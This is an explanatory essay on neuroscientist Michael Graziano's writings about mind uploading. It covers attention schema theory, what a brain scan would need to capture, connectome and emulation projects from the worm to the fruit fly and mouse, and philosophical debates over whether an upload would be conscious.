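# Michael Graziano on mind uploading and digital minds

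## Graziano's theory of consciousness and his writings on uploading

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure in which a machine scans a person's brain in detail and a computer then runs a simulation of it. The simulated mind is called the upload, and the biological person is called the original. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, has argued since 2013 that the procedure is possible in principle and that an upload would believe it was the person scanned. Much of his confidence comes from attention schema theory, his account of why people believe they have conscious experience. The theory grew out of earlier work on how brains control bodies.

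Graziano earned his bachelor's degree at Princeton in 1989 and his doctorate there in 1996, then stayed at Princeton. In the 1990s he and Charles Gross described a set of nerve cells in the monkey brain that respond both when something touches a particular patch of skin and when something comes near it. In the 2000s his laboratory electrically stimulated the monkey motor cortex for half a second at a time, compared with about a hundredth of a second in most earlier protocols. The longer stimulation produced whole actions. At one site, the hand closed in a grip, the arm carried it to the mouth, and the mouth opened. Other neuroscientists disputed the method and his conclusion that this part of the brain holds a map of useful actions. Since about 2010 he has worked on consciousness. He also writes novels and composes music, and a publisher's biography, Press 53's *Michael S. A. Graziano*, describes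 him as an occasional ventriloquist.

Graziano's research on the arm connects to his writings on uploading through one idea, that a brain controls something complicated better when it has a simplified internal model of it. He first studied the brain's model of the body. He then proposed that the brain also keeps a model of its own attention, and that this second model is why people believe they have an inner life. If he is right, that belief depends on information in the brain, and a machine can copy information. In an interview from before 2017, Behavioral Scientist's *Rethinking Consciousness*, he inferred that if engineers can build consciousness, the brain is a massive information processor, and scanning technology improves, then people will at some point scan the pattern of connections in a brain and simulate it.

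### Neurons, synapses and the phonograph

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons and passes signals on, mostly across junctions called synapses. A connectome is the full map of a brain's neurons and their connections. In *TED-Ed Lesson Transcript*, the script of a five-minute animated film from 2019, Graziano says that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and at least a hundred trillion synapses. Nobody has mapped them all. Uploading is also called "whole brain emulation", the term used in *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a page from the McGovern Institute, a brain research institute at MIT.

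In his first essay on mind uploading, published in the online magazine Aeon in December 2013, Graziano used the phonograph to explain why a copy of the brain's wiring would be a copy of the mind. A phonograph reproduces the sound of an orchestra by storing the pattern of vibration, without rebuilding the instruments. The simulation of a brain, he wrote, "will strip away the irrelevant physical structures" in the same way, leaving a second you with your memories, emotions and way of making decisions. The quoted passage appears in SelfAwarePatterns' *Virtual afterlives will transform humanity* (2013), a blog post on the essay.

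The comparison illustrates well that a copy can be faithful in what matters and differ from the original in everything else, but it is weaker in two respects. An engineer who records an orchestra knows which physical quantity to store, and nobody can yet name that quantity for a brain. Graziano concedes this in the TED-Ed script, where he writes that we do not understand the brain well enough to determine what a scan would have to pick up. A record also plays the same performance every time, whereas an upload would have to go on thinking in situations the original never met.

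### Attention schema theory

Graziano proposed the theory in 2011. It starts from the observation that people say they are conscious. Neurons control the muscles used in speech, so the brain must contain information that describes the speaker as conscious, or people could not say this. Graziano objects that nearly all rival theories identify consciousness with some feature of the brain, such as vibrating activity in neurons, without explaining how the experience would then act on neurons so that people could talk about it.

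Graziano (2024) argues in *Illusionism Big and Small* that being conscious is not enough to explain why people say they are. He gives the example of blood flow. Every brain has a complex pattern of blood flow, but nobody can report their own by looking inward, because the brain holds no accessible description of it. For people to know about something in their heads, some process must first turn it into information. The theory is a proposal about what that information is and what it describes.

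Graziano and Webb (2015) set out the theory in three steps in *The attention schema theory*, beginning with attention. The senses deliver far more information than the brain can process in depth, so signals compete, starting in the circuits of the eye, and the winners grow stronger. When a person attends to an apple, the brain's representation of the apple has suppressed its rivals and now has much more influence on memory, decisions and movement. A signal can win because it is intense, as with a loud sound or a bright light, or because a current goal favors it. People can also attend to thoughts and memories, so attention does not require pointing the eyes at anything.

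The second step is a standard result in control engineering, that a controller works better with a model of the thing it controls. The brain, for example, controls the body using a body schema, a running model of the body's shape and position. If the schema is wrong about the arm's position, the hand misses its target. The schema can also include things that are not part of the body. Women who wore feathered hats came to move so that the feathers did not hit anything. Graziano and Webb propose that the brain also uses a model to control attention, which they call the attention schema.

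The attention schema contains no information about competing signals or about cells that inhibit their neighbors, because the brain does not need it to steer attention. The schema describes attention in simplified form, as something inside the person that takes hold of the apple and makes it possible to act on it. The brain links this description to its models of itself and the apple, and the person can then report, "I am aware of the apple." Because the description includes no mechanism, the person also reports that awareness has no mechanism and is a non-physical something inside the head. Graziano and Webb write that the brain "concludes" it has subjective experience. They mean little more than that this description is the only relevant information available to thought and speech, and that thought and speech follow it. Color is a milder example. An apple reflects a complicated spectrum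 of light, the brain reduces the spectrum to red, and people report red.

The theory holds that awareness is a model that helps to control attention, so it predicts that people can attend to something without being aware of it, but with poorer control. Graziano and Webb reviewed the experiments on attention without awareness and found that at least some of them show this loss of control. This support is modest, and it comes from the theory's own proponents. Graziano also cites a hundred years of data in which attention and reported experience nearly always occur together, but those data could also fit other theories.

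Philosophers would class Graziano's theory as illusionism, the family of views on which consciousness is not exactly what people think it is. He accepts the classification but dislikes the word. In the 2024 paper he imagines a photograph of a house that has been photocopied until it is black and white, blurred and almost unrecognizable. Someone who took the picture literally would look for a flat house three inches tall with smudged edges, while someone who called it a fake would deny that there was any house. He thinks most people take "consciousness is an illusion" to mean the second kind of denial. He prefers "caricature", because a caricature is always of somebody. In his theory, the brain's caricature depicts attention, a physical process, and is useful because the brain controls attention with it. He also considers the view that the model depicts nothing at all, but judges it unlikely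 because evolution would hardly have produced a model that uses energy to represent nothing, let alone a similar one in almost every human brain.

People apply the same kind of model to one another. Someone who sees a friend eyeing a plate of cookies thinks "she's aware of the cookies" and can guess what her hand will do next, without working out the state of her neurons. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, Graziano says one of the starting points of the theory was noticing, with his colleagues, that people attribute awareness to others, and then that they do essentially the same to themselves. In lectures he illustrates this with a puppet named Kevin. Graziano told The Daily Princetonian (2018) that Kevin seems conscious because the people watching generate a model of a mind and project it onto him. Since that impression is false, the way an upload talks may not be a reliable sign that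 it is conscious.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore regards this shift, from asking how a brain generates consciousness to asking why people attribute it, as the less controversial part of the theory. In *Review of Rethinking Consciousness*, Blackmore (2019) finds the rest harder to follow and describes a "painful" struggle to work out what it means for consciousness.

Nothing in the three steps depends on living tissue, so they apply fairly directly to uploading. The 2024 paper follows a character, Bob, who insists that he has conscious experience, and Graziano remarks near the end that Bob could just as well be an artificial neural network. A simulation that reproduced all of a brain's processing would also reproduce its attention schema, so the upload would insist that it has conscious experience as firmly as the original does, though this doesn't settle whether anyone else should believe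 it.

The theory covers much less than a whole mind, though. ChadGayle, in *ChadGayle reviewed Rethinking Consciousness by Anon*, a reader's review of Graziano's 2019 book, grants that the schema could explain how a person is aware of a thought, but asks what a thought is and how it arises. An upload would also need the thoughts themselves, as well as memory and character. Attention schema theory does not help Graziano with any of these, so he has to rely on the scan being complete.

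### Essays, interviews and a book

Graziano has written and spoken about uploading almost entirely for general readers. His Aeon essay, "Virtual afterlives will transform humanity", came out in the same year as his book *Consciousness and the Social Brain*. In the essay, he argued that uploading was almost certainly possible and sketched what it might do to society. About the middle of 2015, Andy McKenzie asked him whether he still thought so, in an interview for the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research on preserving brains after death. Graziano replied that uploading is "possible and even inevitable" (*Michael Graziano on The Evolution of Consciousness and Mind Uploading*). The interview is undated, but McKenzie calls the Aeon essay a year and a half old. The Behavioral Scientist conversation is from roughly the same period and was mostly about Graziano's theory. Copied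 minds came up when the interviewer asked how people would conceive of consciousness in 300 years.

In July 2016 Graziano returned to the subject in an essay for The Atlantic, this time defending the claim that a simulated brain would be conscious and asking who would get access to a digital afterlife. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *The challenges of copying a mind* (2016) quotes his remarks on scanning and consciousness. Another blog post, *Neuroscientist explores the ethical quandries of a digital afterlife* (2016), quotes the essay's closing passage, in which he calls the whole thing "an ethical nightmare" and then says he remains optimistic.

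Graziano covers these subjects at book length in *Rethinking Consciousness* (2019). In an early passage that the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, he says he wants a theory that applies equally to brains and artificial machines. Most of the book is about the theory and how consciousness evolved, and the last two chapters deal with artificial consciousness and uploading. According to W. W. Norton's description of the book, the theory implies that uploading will be possible.

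An essay in the Wall Street Journal addressed the question for newspaper readers in the same year. The TED-Ed film followed on October 29, 2019, according to *How close are we to uploading our minds?* (2020), its entry in the television database TheTVDB. The film explains to beginners what a scan would have to capture and ends with open questions, including what rights uploads would have and whether people should make them at all. The most recent item is a podcast, *Is Conscious AI Safer Than The Alternative?*, apparently from early 2026, by the Partnership for Research Into Sentient Machines (PRISM). It is mainly about the question in its title, but part of the conversation covers uploading, including what Graziano calls the branching problem, in which one life seems to have continued as two after a scan that leaves the original alive.

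None of these is a technical paper on how to upload a mind. Graziano argues for his theory in journal articles from 2015 and 2024, and in the later one he expressly declines to discuss artificial consciousness. His laboratory tests the theory on people, using MRI among other methods, and does not build brain simulations. He is extrapolating from neuroscience when he writes about uploading, so his views carry a good deal of weight on what a brain does and rather less on when a machine will be able to copy one. His forecasts have changed from one text to the next.

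Anyone who tried to act on Graziano's argument would face three tasks, in a fixed order. The first is to copy the brain, which means choosing what to scan and at what resolution, and then getting the copy to run. The second is to judge whether the copy is conscious. If the original person survives the scan, the third is for both of them, and everyone who knows them, to settle who the upload is and how it will live among people.

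## Copying a brain: what to scan, at what resolution, and how to run it

### What a scan has to record

Graziano's list of what a scan has to record grew over the years. In his 2015 interview with the Brain Preservation Foundation, he listed the thin "wires" that sprout from neurons and the synapses between them. He thought this would be enough for a first crude upload, but said nobody knew whether a full copy would need detail down to the molecules. In his 2016 Atlantic essay, which SelfAwarePatterns quotes, he wrote that a scanner could ignore individual atoms but would have to capture the type of each neuron and synapse, how large or active the synapse is, which neurotransmitter (the chemical that carries the signal across) it uses, and how fast the cell makes and reabsorbs that chemical. In the 2019 TED-Ed film, he added that there are hundreds or possibly thousands of kinds of synapse,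 and that some grow or shrink rapidly as a person learns. Some neurons also release neurotransmitters that affect many other neurons at once.

Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* supports the last item. The worm has some 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, because some of them pass through chemicals released outside the synapses. A scan that recorded only the connections between neurons would miss this, even in an animal with so few of them.

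Graziano's 2019 list also includes glia, the cells that surround neurons. At least some glia produce signals that influence how the brain processes information. He reports that some scientists say glia may outnumber neurons by as many as ten to one. This is an old textbook figure, and direct cell counts since 2009 have put the human ratio at about one to one, so including glia would roughly double the number of cells to scan. It is still unknown whether an upload needs glia at all. Zanichelli and colleagues list them among many things that may or may not matter, along with hormones and gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between neurons.

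Graziano pointed out in the Atlantic that a brain exchanges signals with the nerves and glands in the rest of the body. Someone has to supply those signals to an upload, whose emotions may depend on them.

### The numbers at each resolution

A scanner in effect divides the brain into small cubes and records something about each one. Halving the side of the cube multiplies the number of cubes by eight. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, which gives these totals:

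| Side of each cube | Why this figure | Cubes in a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 millimeter | Graziano's figure for the best MRI | about 10 million |
| 1 micron (0.001 millimeter) | His 2019 figure for detecting a synapse | about 10^15 |
| 100 nanometers (0.1 micron) | His 2015 figure for a first crude upload | about 10^18 |
| 10 nanometers | Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for mapping synapses | about 10^21 |

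A scan at half-millimeter resolution combines an average of about 9,000 neurons and ten million synapses into each reading. Scanning at one-micron resolution takes 125 million times as many readings.

Graziano's two figures for synapses may be consistent, because he adds in the film that finding out the kind and strength of a synapse would take better resolution than a micron. A micron may be enough to detect a synapse, but it is too coarse to trace the wires that lead to it, many of which are thinner than that. People who map the brain's wiring work at a finer scale than either of his figures. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of one human brain at 10 nanometers would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Compression can shrink this by a factor of up to 128, but the 2015 figure probably understated the raw data by about a thousandfold.

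MRI, the best method for living people, is far from achieving any of this. An MRI machine reads faint signals from hydrogen atoms in a strong magnetic field. Smaller cubes of tissue give fainter signals, so finer images need a stronger field, which requires higher-frequency radio waves that heat the body. Graziano says in the film that a field strong enough to show the details of individual synapses would "cook a person's tissues". In 2024 the Iseult scanner near Paris, the most powerful yet used on people, produced images with details 0.2 millimeter across in slices a millimeter thick. Each piece of tissue measured at that resolution has about a third of the volume of the half-millimeter cubes Graziano had in mind, but 40 million times the volume of a one-micron cube.

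An electron microscope can easily resolve a synapse, but only in a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove the brain, cut it into slices some tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Graziano says that this technology too is "nowhere near good enough". His criticism is fair for the amount of tissue the method can handle, but not for its resolution. The more serious shortcoming is that electron micrographs show shapes and very little chemistry, so they leave out much of his 2016 list. They cannot show how fast a cell makes a neurotransmitter, for example, because the cell has stopped making it. Expansion microscopy, a newer method that also requires a dead brain, swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve synapses, and it can also label proteins. The case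 that troubles philosophers most, in which the original and the upload both survive, would therefore require a scanner that can capture this detail in a living brain, and nobody knows how to build one.

### From the worm to a cubic millimeter of mouse

In 2019 Graziano said that a human brain holds "a hundred million times as many details" as the roundworm's. This is about right for neurons, since a human brain has 86 billion and the worm, by the usual count, has 302, a ratio of 285 million. It is much too low for synapses. The worm has about 7,000, including its junctions with muscles, and a human brain has at least a hundred trillion, or 14 billion times as many. Mapping synapses is most of the work, so his figure understates the job by a factor of more than a hundred.

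The fruit fly's brain is the largest that anyone has mapped completely. A map of about half of it came out in January 2020. According to the website Neuroscience Of, which wrongly describes that map as the entire connectome, the project covered 25,000 neurons, took 12 years and cost more than $40 million. People spent an estimated 50 to 100 person-years correcting the software's errors. Four years later, the FlyWire project published a map of a whole female brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of correction. In 2025, another group released a map of a male's entire central nervous system.

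In mammals, researchers have mapped only samples. The largest is a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the mouse's brain, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is slightly fewer neurons than the whole fly brain has, but ten times as many synapses. The images take up more than a petabyte (a thousand terabytes), and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of a brain, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

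The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm map and about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion. A summary of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects a price of about a dollar per neuron by 2030, and uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human as its thresholds.

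The projection depends mainly on replacing human proofreaders. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest software has reduced errors enough that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging. If this holds for a whole brain, it would eliminate most of the cost Wellcome estimated. Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect a complete map of the mouse brain in 10 to 15 years.

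### Running the copy

Graziano has called the simulation side of uploading "all but solved". His reasons, given in the TED-Ed film, are that computing power and storage, the main obstacles, improve every year and that artificial neural networks already run search engines and self-driving cars.

Graziano is nearly right about the hardware. SelfAwarePatterns objected in 2016 that a computer would have to imitate the brain's machinery as well as its information processing, that such emulation is slow, and that chips were approaching the limits of miniaturization. Computing capacity has since grown enough to make this objection less pressing. Using simplified models of neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 10^14 operations per second, which a single advanced chip can do, and one to two terabytes of memory, which is several times what such a chip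 holds. With the same amount of memory per neuron, a human brain would need between one and three petabytes, which the largest supercomputers already have. Engineers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters, but with very simple neurons and connections that weren't copied from any person's brain.

Artificial neural networks are poor evidence for what to run, because their units have no cell types and usually no spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons signal. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a model that only matches a system's outputs from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation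 of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that it was missing. Graziano's upload has to be an emulation in this sense, because he expects it to have the original's memories.

The worm shows how difficult that is. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl, but its creators had to guess many of the neurons' electrical properties from those of other species. For years the simulated neurons sent signals to the body but received no feedback from the senses. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, added that feedback. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and moves in a realistic zigzag toward an attractive chemical. No simulation yet includes neuropeptides, signaling molecules of which the worm has more than 300. In the McGovern Institute's article, Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Ed Boyden's group at MIT, concludes from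 the worm that nobody can simulate a brain from its wiring alone. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

Results from the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated more than 127,000 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it passes a threshold. The team inferred from the likely neurotransmitter whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets, and then had only one number left to adjust, the overall strength of a synapse. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses a second drove a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. The model then got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that wiring carries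 a great deal of information about function, at least for simple reflex-like behavior. The model has no learning, hunger or hormones, though, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. (Shiu is also an author of the survey that reports these figures.)

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, said that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim of a complete brain emulation connected to a virtual body. In a video, the fly follows taste cues toward food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates Shiu's brain model,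 and reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than a thousand. Separate software, which learned to walk by imitating real flies, moves the legs. The brain model mostly steers that software, sets its speed, and triggers behaviors. Vision has almost no effect on what the virtual fly does.

Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington responded within weeks, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Her team attached a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and used trial-and-error learning to connect the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs. The fly walked, so walking is very weak evidence about the simulated brain controlling the body. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thinks a random network might work just as well. Shiu partly agreed, saying Eon's fly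 "is not a full blown copy". The criticism weakens his 2024 model much less, because researchers tested its predictions against real flies without any virtual body.

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* raises another objection, which is more relevant to Graziano. An upload should carry the memories and synaptic strengths of one individual, but Eon's fly is a generic model. Even the worm's wiring diagram combined several animals, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms.

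Eon's fly also illustrates Graziano's point about the body. The company describes linking brain and body as a central difficulty, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect movements such as turning. A human upload would need similar settings for speech, breathing and digestion, or convincing substitutes for those functions.

The most ambitious attempt for a mammal so far is a neuron-by-neuron simulation of the whole mouse cortex at rest, which the Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran on the Fugaku supercomputer in 2025. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the team must have estimated most of the wiring, and the result mainly demonstrates computing power.

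### Errors in the copy, and its upkeep

Graziano warns in the film that if a scan misses or distorts necessary information, "there's no telling what ruined version of a mind might emerge". Neuroscience Of reports that in *Rethinking Consciousness* he compares small errors to a concussion, in which slight swelling of the brain can cause months of headaches, dizziness and memory problems. A scan that got 99.9 percent of synapses right would still get a hundred billion wrong.

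The comparison works for scattered errors but probably not for systematic ones, which are likely more dangerous. Most people recover from a concussion, and worms function normally despite quite different synapses from one worm to the next, so nervous systems tolerate a good deal of scattered variation. But when researchers altered a model of the fly's visual system, they found that it depended heavily on whether each synapse excites or inhibits. A scanner that misread one kind of neurotransmitter would repeat that mistake throughout the brain, producing a pattern of errors unlike the variation among healthy people.

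Checking the copy would also be difficult. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that the activity inside an emulation must match the activity in the living brain, and that good behavior alone is not enough. But nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. The record for a mouse is about a million neurons, or a little over one percent, and recordings from people cover tiny regions. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a recent review concluding that "digital twins" of individual human brains depend on how much of the living brain researchers can measure as well as on computing power. After a destructive scan there would be no living brain left to compare. Friends and relatives could say whether the upload seemed like the person they knew, but only from its behavior.

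A faithful copy would then need maintenance. Graziano says in the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 109* that futurists tend to treat technology as permanent and bodies as fragile, whereas a body that gets proper care lasts 90 to 100 years and a typical machine lasts about ten. This is a useful correction to talk of digital immortality, but an upload could outlast its hardware, as files do, if people kept copying it to new machines. They would have to do this about ten times a century, and somebody would have to pay for the machines and the electricity.

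### His forecasts

Graziano's forecasts differ partly because some are about a crude copy of an animal's brain and others are about copying a person. In 2015 he thought that "a first crude pass" would be technically possible within fifty years, and that someone would try it on a mouse or a frog and then gradually refine it. A year later, given everything that would have to be measured, the technology for copying a person sounded to him as if it were "centuries in the future", and in the 2019 film uploading is "likely hundreds of years away". These forecasts are compatible, but he does seem to have changed his mind about scanning. In 2015 he hoped for something like an MRI that could resolve synapses and saw no fundamental technical limit, but by 2019 he said this would take fundamentally new technology.

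On the PRISM podcast in 2026, Graziano compared the technological challenge of copying a brain to that of detecting gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected in 2015. The comparison suits a project that breaks no law of nature but needs extraordinary instruments. If the comparison also applies to the time required, it implies a wait closer to one century than to several.

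Progress since 2019 supports Graziano's forecast about animals, which may be too cautious. A useful model of a fly's brain appeared nine years into the fifty-year period he gave, and if the mouse map arrives on schedule, more than twenty years will remain to use it. The overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says it is increasingly plausible that researchers could faithfully capture brains of under a million neurons, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars.

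"Centuries" now looks too long an estimate for mapping a dead human brain, because the cost per neuron has dropped by more than 99 percent and software does most of the tracing. It remains a reasonable guess for scanning a living one, since MRI has improved by about a factor of three since 2019 and needs to improve by roughly another factor of forty million. The time needed to get from a map to a working mind is the hardest to estimate. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, and their best simulations can crawl toward a chemical but cannot reproduce most of what a worm does.

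## Judging whether an upload is conscious

Graziano expects that if the scan and the simulation both worked, the upload would say it was conscious when asked. A person says "I am conscious" because the brain holds information to that effect. An accurate copy of the brain would hold the same information and process it in the same way, so it would reach the same conclusion and state it with the same certainty.

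Attention schema theory begins with the same point about speech. Graziano adds that the information comes from a model that the brain builds automatically. Just as someone looking at an apple can't choose to see a banana, people can't simply decide to stop taking themselves to be conscious, and neither could an accurate upload.

The argument applies only to an emulation, not to a program that merely gives the right answers. A program that looked up a person's response to every possible question in a gigantic table would also answer yes when asked if it was conscious, but it would contain no model of attention. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, propose a standard that excludes such a table. Disturbing any relevant part of the copy must affect its other parts in the same way as the matching disturbance in the original.

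### Claiming to be conscious and being conscious

Almost any theory of consciousness allows that an accurate upload would claim to be conscious, including theories on which the claim would be false. To show that the claim would be true, Graziano relies on attention schema theory. According to the theory, a conscious person has attention, a simplified model of that attention, and beliefs that come from the model, and consciousness requires nothing else. He writes that asking which of these contains the consciousness is like asking which part of a car contains its "drive-around essence". An accurate upload would have the same attention, model and beliefs, so under this theory it would be conscious in the same sense as a person.

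This works only if attention survives the move to a computer. Critics of uploading often say that a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated rainstorm is wet. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, replies that some properties, such as wetness, depend on material, while others depend on organization, which is why a simulated computer really is a computer. Attention also seems to depend on organization. It consists of some signals gaining more influence than others over what happens next, and this really happens in a running simulation.

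The premise will not satisfy anyone who thinks the taste of coffee is more than all the information the brain has about it. In 2016 Graziano wrote flatly that a simulated brain "would have a conscious experience". His 2024 paper supports the more careful claim that an upload would have whatever people have.

### Integrated information theory

Graziano went further in the same 2016 essay, which SelfAwarePatterns quotes: "in every theory grounded in neuroscience, a computer-simulated brain would be conscious". He excepted only mystical theories and theories that depend on a loose analogy to quantum mechanics. He was wrong, because integrated information theory, one of the best-known theories in the field, is also an exception. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory, and Christof Koch has helped to promote it. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015),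 Tononi and Koch hold that a digitally simulated brain would not be conscious.

In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), Tononi and Koch start with features they think every experience has, such as being unified, and ask what a physical system would need in order to have them. They conclude that its parts must affect one another as a whole. To measure this, one would put the parts into every possible state and work out how much one could tell from each state about what the system was doing a moment earlier and what it will do next. One would then find the cut through the system that changes these relationships least. The size of that change is Φ (phi), which they take to be the amount of consciousness. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system is just a collection of parts.

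A network whose signals run only from input to output always has a Φ of zero, because its later parts never affect its earlier ones. Tononi and Koch describe a simple network with loops and a larger one-way network that does exactly the same things. Only the network with loops has any Φ, so by this measure behavior alone cannot show whether a system is conscious.

They judge digital computers in a similar way. The theory applies to the physical machine, where a simulated neuron is only a pattern in the activity of many transistors. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which defends the theory, argues that a computer would probably count as many separate parts, none with any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it was running. A simulated brain would then be no more conscious than a spreadsheet on the same machine.

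*The Problem with Phi* reports that Tononi and Koch think an electronic device would be conscious if its physical connections and dynamics resembled the brain's. On their view, the same scan could produce a conscious upload on one machine and an unconscious one on another, even though both would say the same things. If they are right, running the scan on an ordinary supercomputer won't produce a conscious upload. Engineers will have to use the scan to build and physically connect billions of artificial neurons.

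Graziano could reply that this theory isn't grounded in neuroscience. In 2024 he classed it among "magical mind" theories and cited an open letter in which researchers called it pseudoscience. But the theory has made at least one successful prediction. When researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex of someone who is awake, the response is widespread and complex, while in deep sleep or under anesthesia it is either local or much more uniform. Other theories could also explain this result, so it gives this one only limited support, but it is neuroscientific evidence.

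Graziano's stronger reply is his general objection that rival theories don't explain how an experience could act on neurons so that people can talk about it. He writes that the brain would need "consciousness Geiger counters", cells that respond to feelings as the retina responds to light, and nobody has found any.

Tononi and Koch could answer that they identify experience with the system's causal structure, so no separate feeling has to affect the neurons. But a case from their own paper suggests the problem remains. They hold that neurons that happen to be silent contribute to experience, but would not if a drug had silenced them, even with identical activity. Since activity drives speech, a person would say the same words at that moment in either case. The drug would change the experience without changing the report, and scientists depend on reports to know when someone is conscious.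 This is a good reason to doubt what the theory implies about computers, though it doesn't prove the theory false.

Graziano also proposes a revised version, in which the brain detects how integrated its information is and people report a simplified model of this integration. A simulation would copy the model along with everything else, so the objection to uploads would largely disappear. He admits that the theory's supporters are unlikely to accept the revision.

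### Theories that require a living body

Some neuroscientists link consciousness to the body. Antonio Damasio argues that feelings begin with the brain monitoring the body's condition. Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, because brains evolved to keep a body within the narrow limits it needs to survive. These theories are based on physiology, not mysticism or quantum mechanics, so they are further exceptions to Graziano's claim about "every theory".

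Whether body-based theories of consciousness rule out uploads depends on what the body contributes. If it contributes signals about heartbeat, breathing and hormone levels, a simulated body could send the same signals. Damasio's approach allows for this, and he has co-written a proposal for robots that would have something like feelings because they had vulnerable bodies to protect. But if consciousness requires cells that actually use energy and die when regulation fails, as Seth thinks possible, no program would be enough, because simulated cells don't actually do either.

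No experiment so far can decide between these possibilities, because every creature that scientists confidently regard as conscious has both a suitable brain and a living body. Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious should identify what it lacks. Metabolism is a definite answer, but it raises Graziano's question about reports again. An accurate upload without metabolism would describe its experience exactly as a living person does, so metabolism would not be needed to explain the description. Chalmers adds that the lack of an explanation for how silicon could produce consciousness is no evidence that it can't, because nobody can explain how living neurons do it either.

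### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's main argument for conscious uploads doesn't assume any particular theory of consciousness. He imagines a tiny device that attaches itself to a neuron, learns to do exactly what the neuron does, and then takes its place. Other devices do the same until no neurons remain. If every replacement is perfect, the person keeps behaving as before and never reports a change.

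The person's experience must then vanish suddenly, fade gradually or continue. If it vanished when a device replaced one particular neuron, one could replace that neuron in ten smaller stages and ask which stage made it vanish. If one kept dividing the stages this way, the person's whole inner life would eventually depend on a speck of tissue, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, some people would lose all color from their experience and still sincerely insist that the world looked as vivid as ever. He finds this implausible too, and concludes that experience would continue.

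The argument is weaker against integrated information theory, because Tononi and Koch already accept sudden changes of this kind. They predict that if someone gradually weakened the 200 million fibers connecting the two halves of the brain, a minimal change in communication between the halves would at some point abruptly split one mind into two.

Chalmers's case against fading also assumes that a healthy person cannot be badly wrong about their own experience. That is awkward for Graziano, who thinks everyone's idea of their own experience is distorted. But he has a simpler reason to rule out fading, which is that his theory leaves nothing else to fade if the brain's model of attention and the attention itself are intact at every stage.

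Chalmers predicts that meeting friends and relatives with partly replaced brains would convince most people that uploads are conscious. He is probably right, but their conviction would be poor evidence that uploads are conscious, because Graziano's audiences also have the impression that his puppet Kevin is conscious.

### Checking more than the upload's word

Attention schema theory at least suggests looking for activity in the simulated brain that tracks the state of its attention. Investigators could then disable that activity and see what changed. Graziano's laboratory has evidence pointing to the temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, though he says the schema could be elsewhere or spread across many areas.

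If the theory is right, a sudden flash would still capture the upload's attention, but the upload would struggle to sustain attention or ignore distractions. It should also stop claiming awareness in the usual way. If it kept saying "I am aware of the apple", its claims must have another source. Investigators could then restore the simulation exactly, which they could not do with a living brain.

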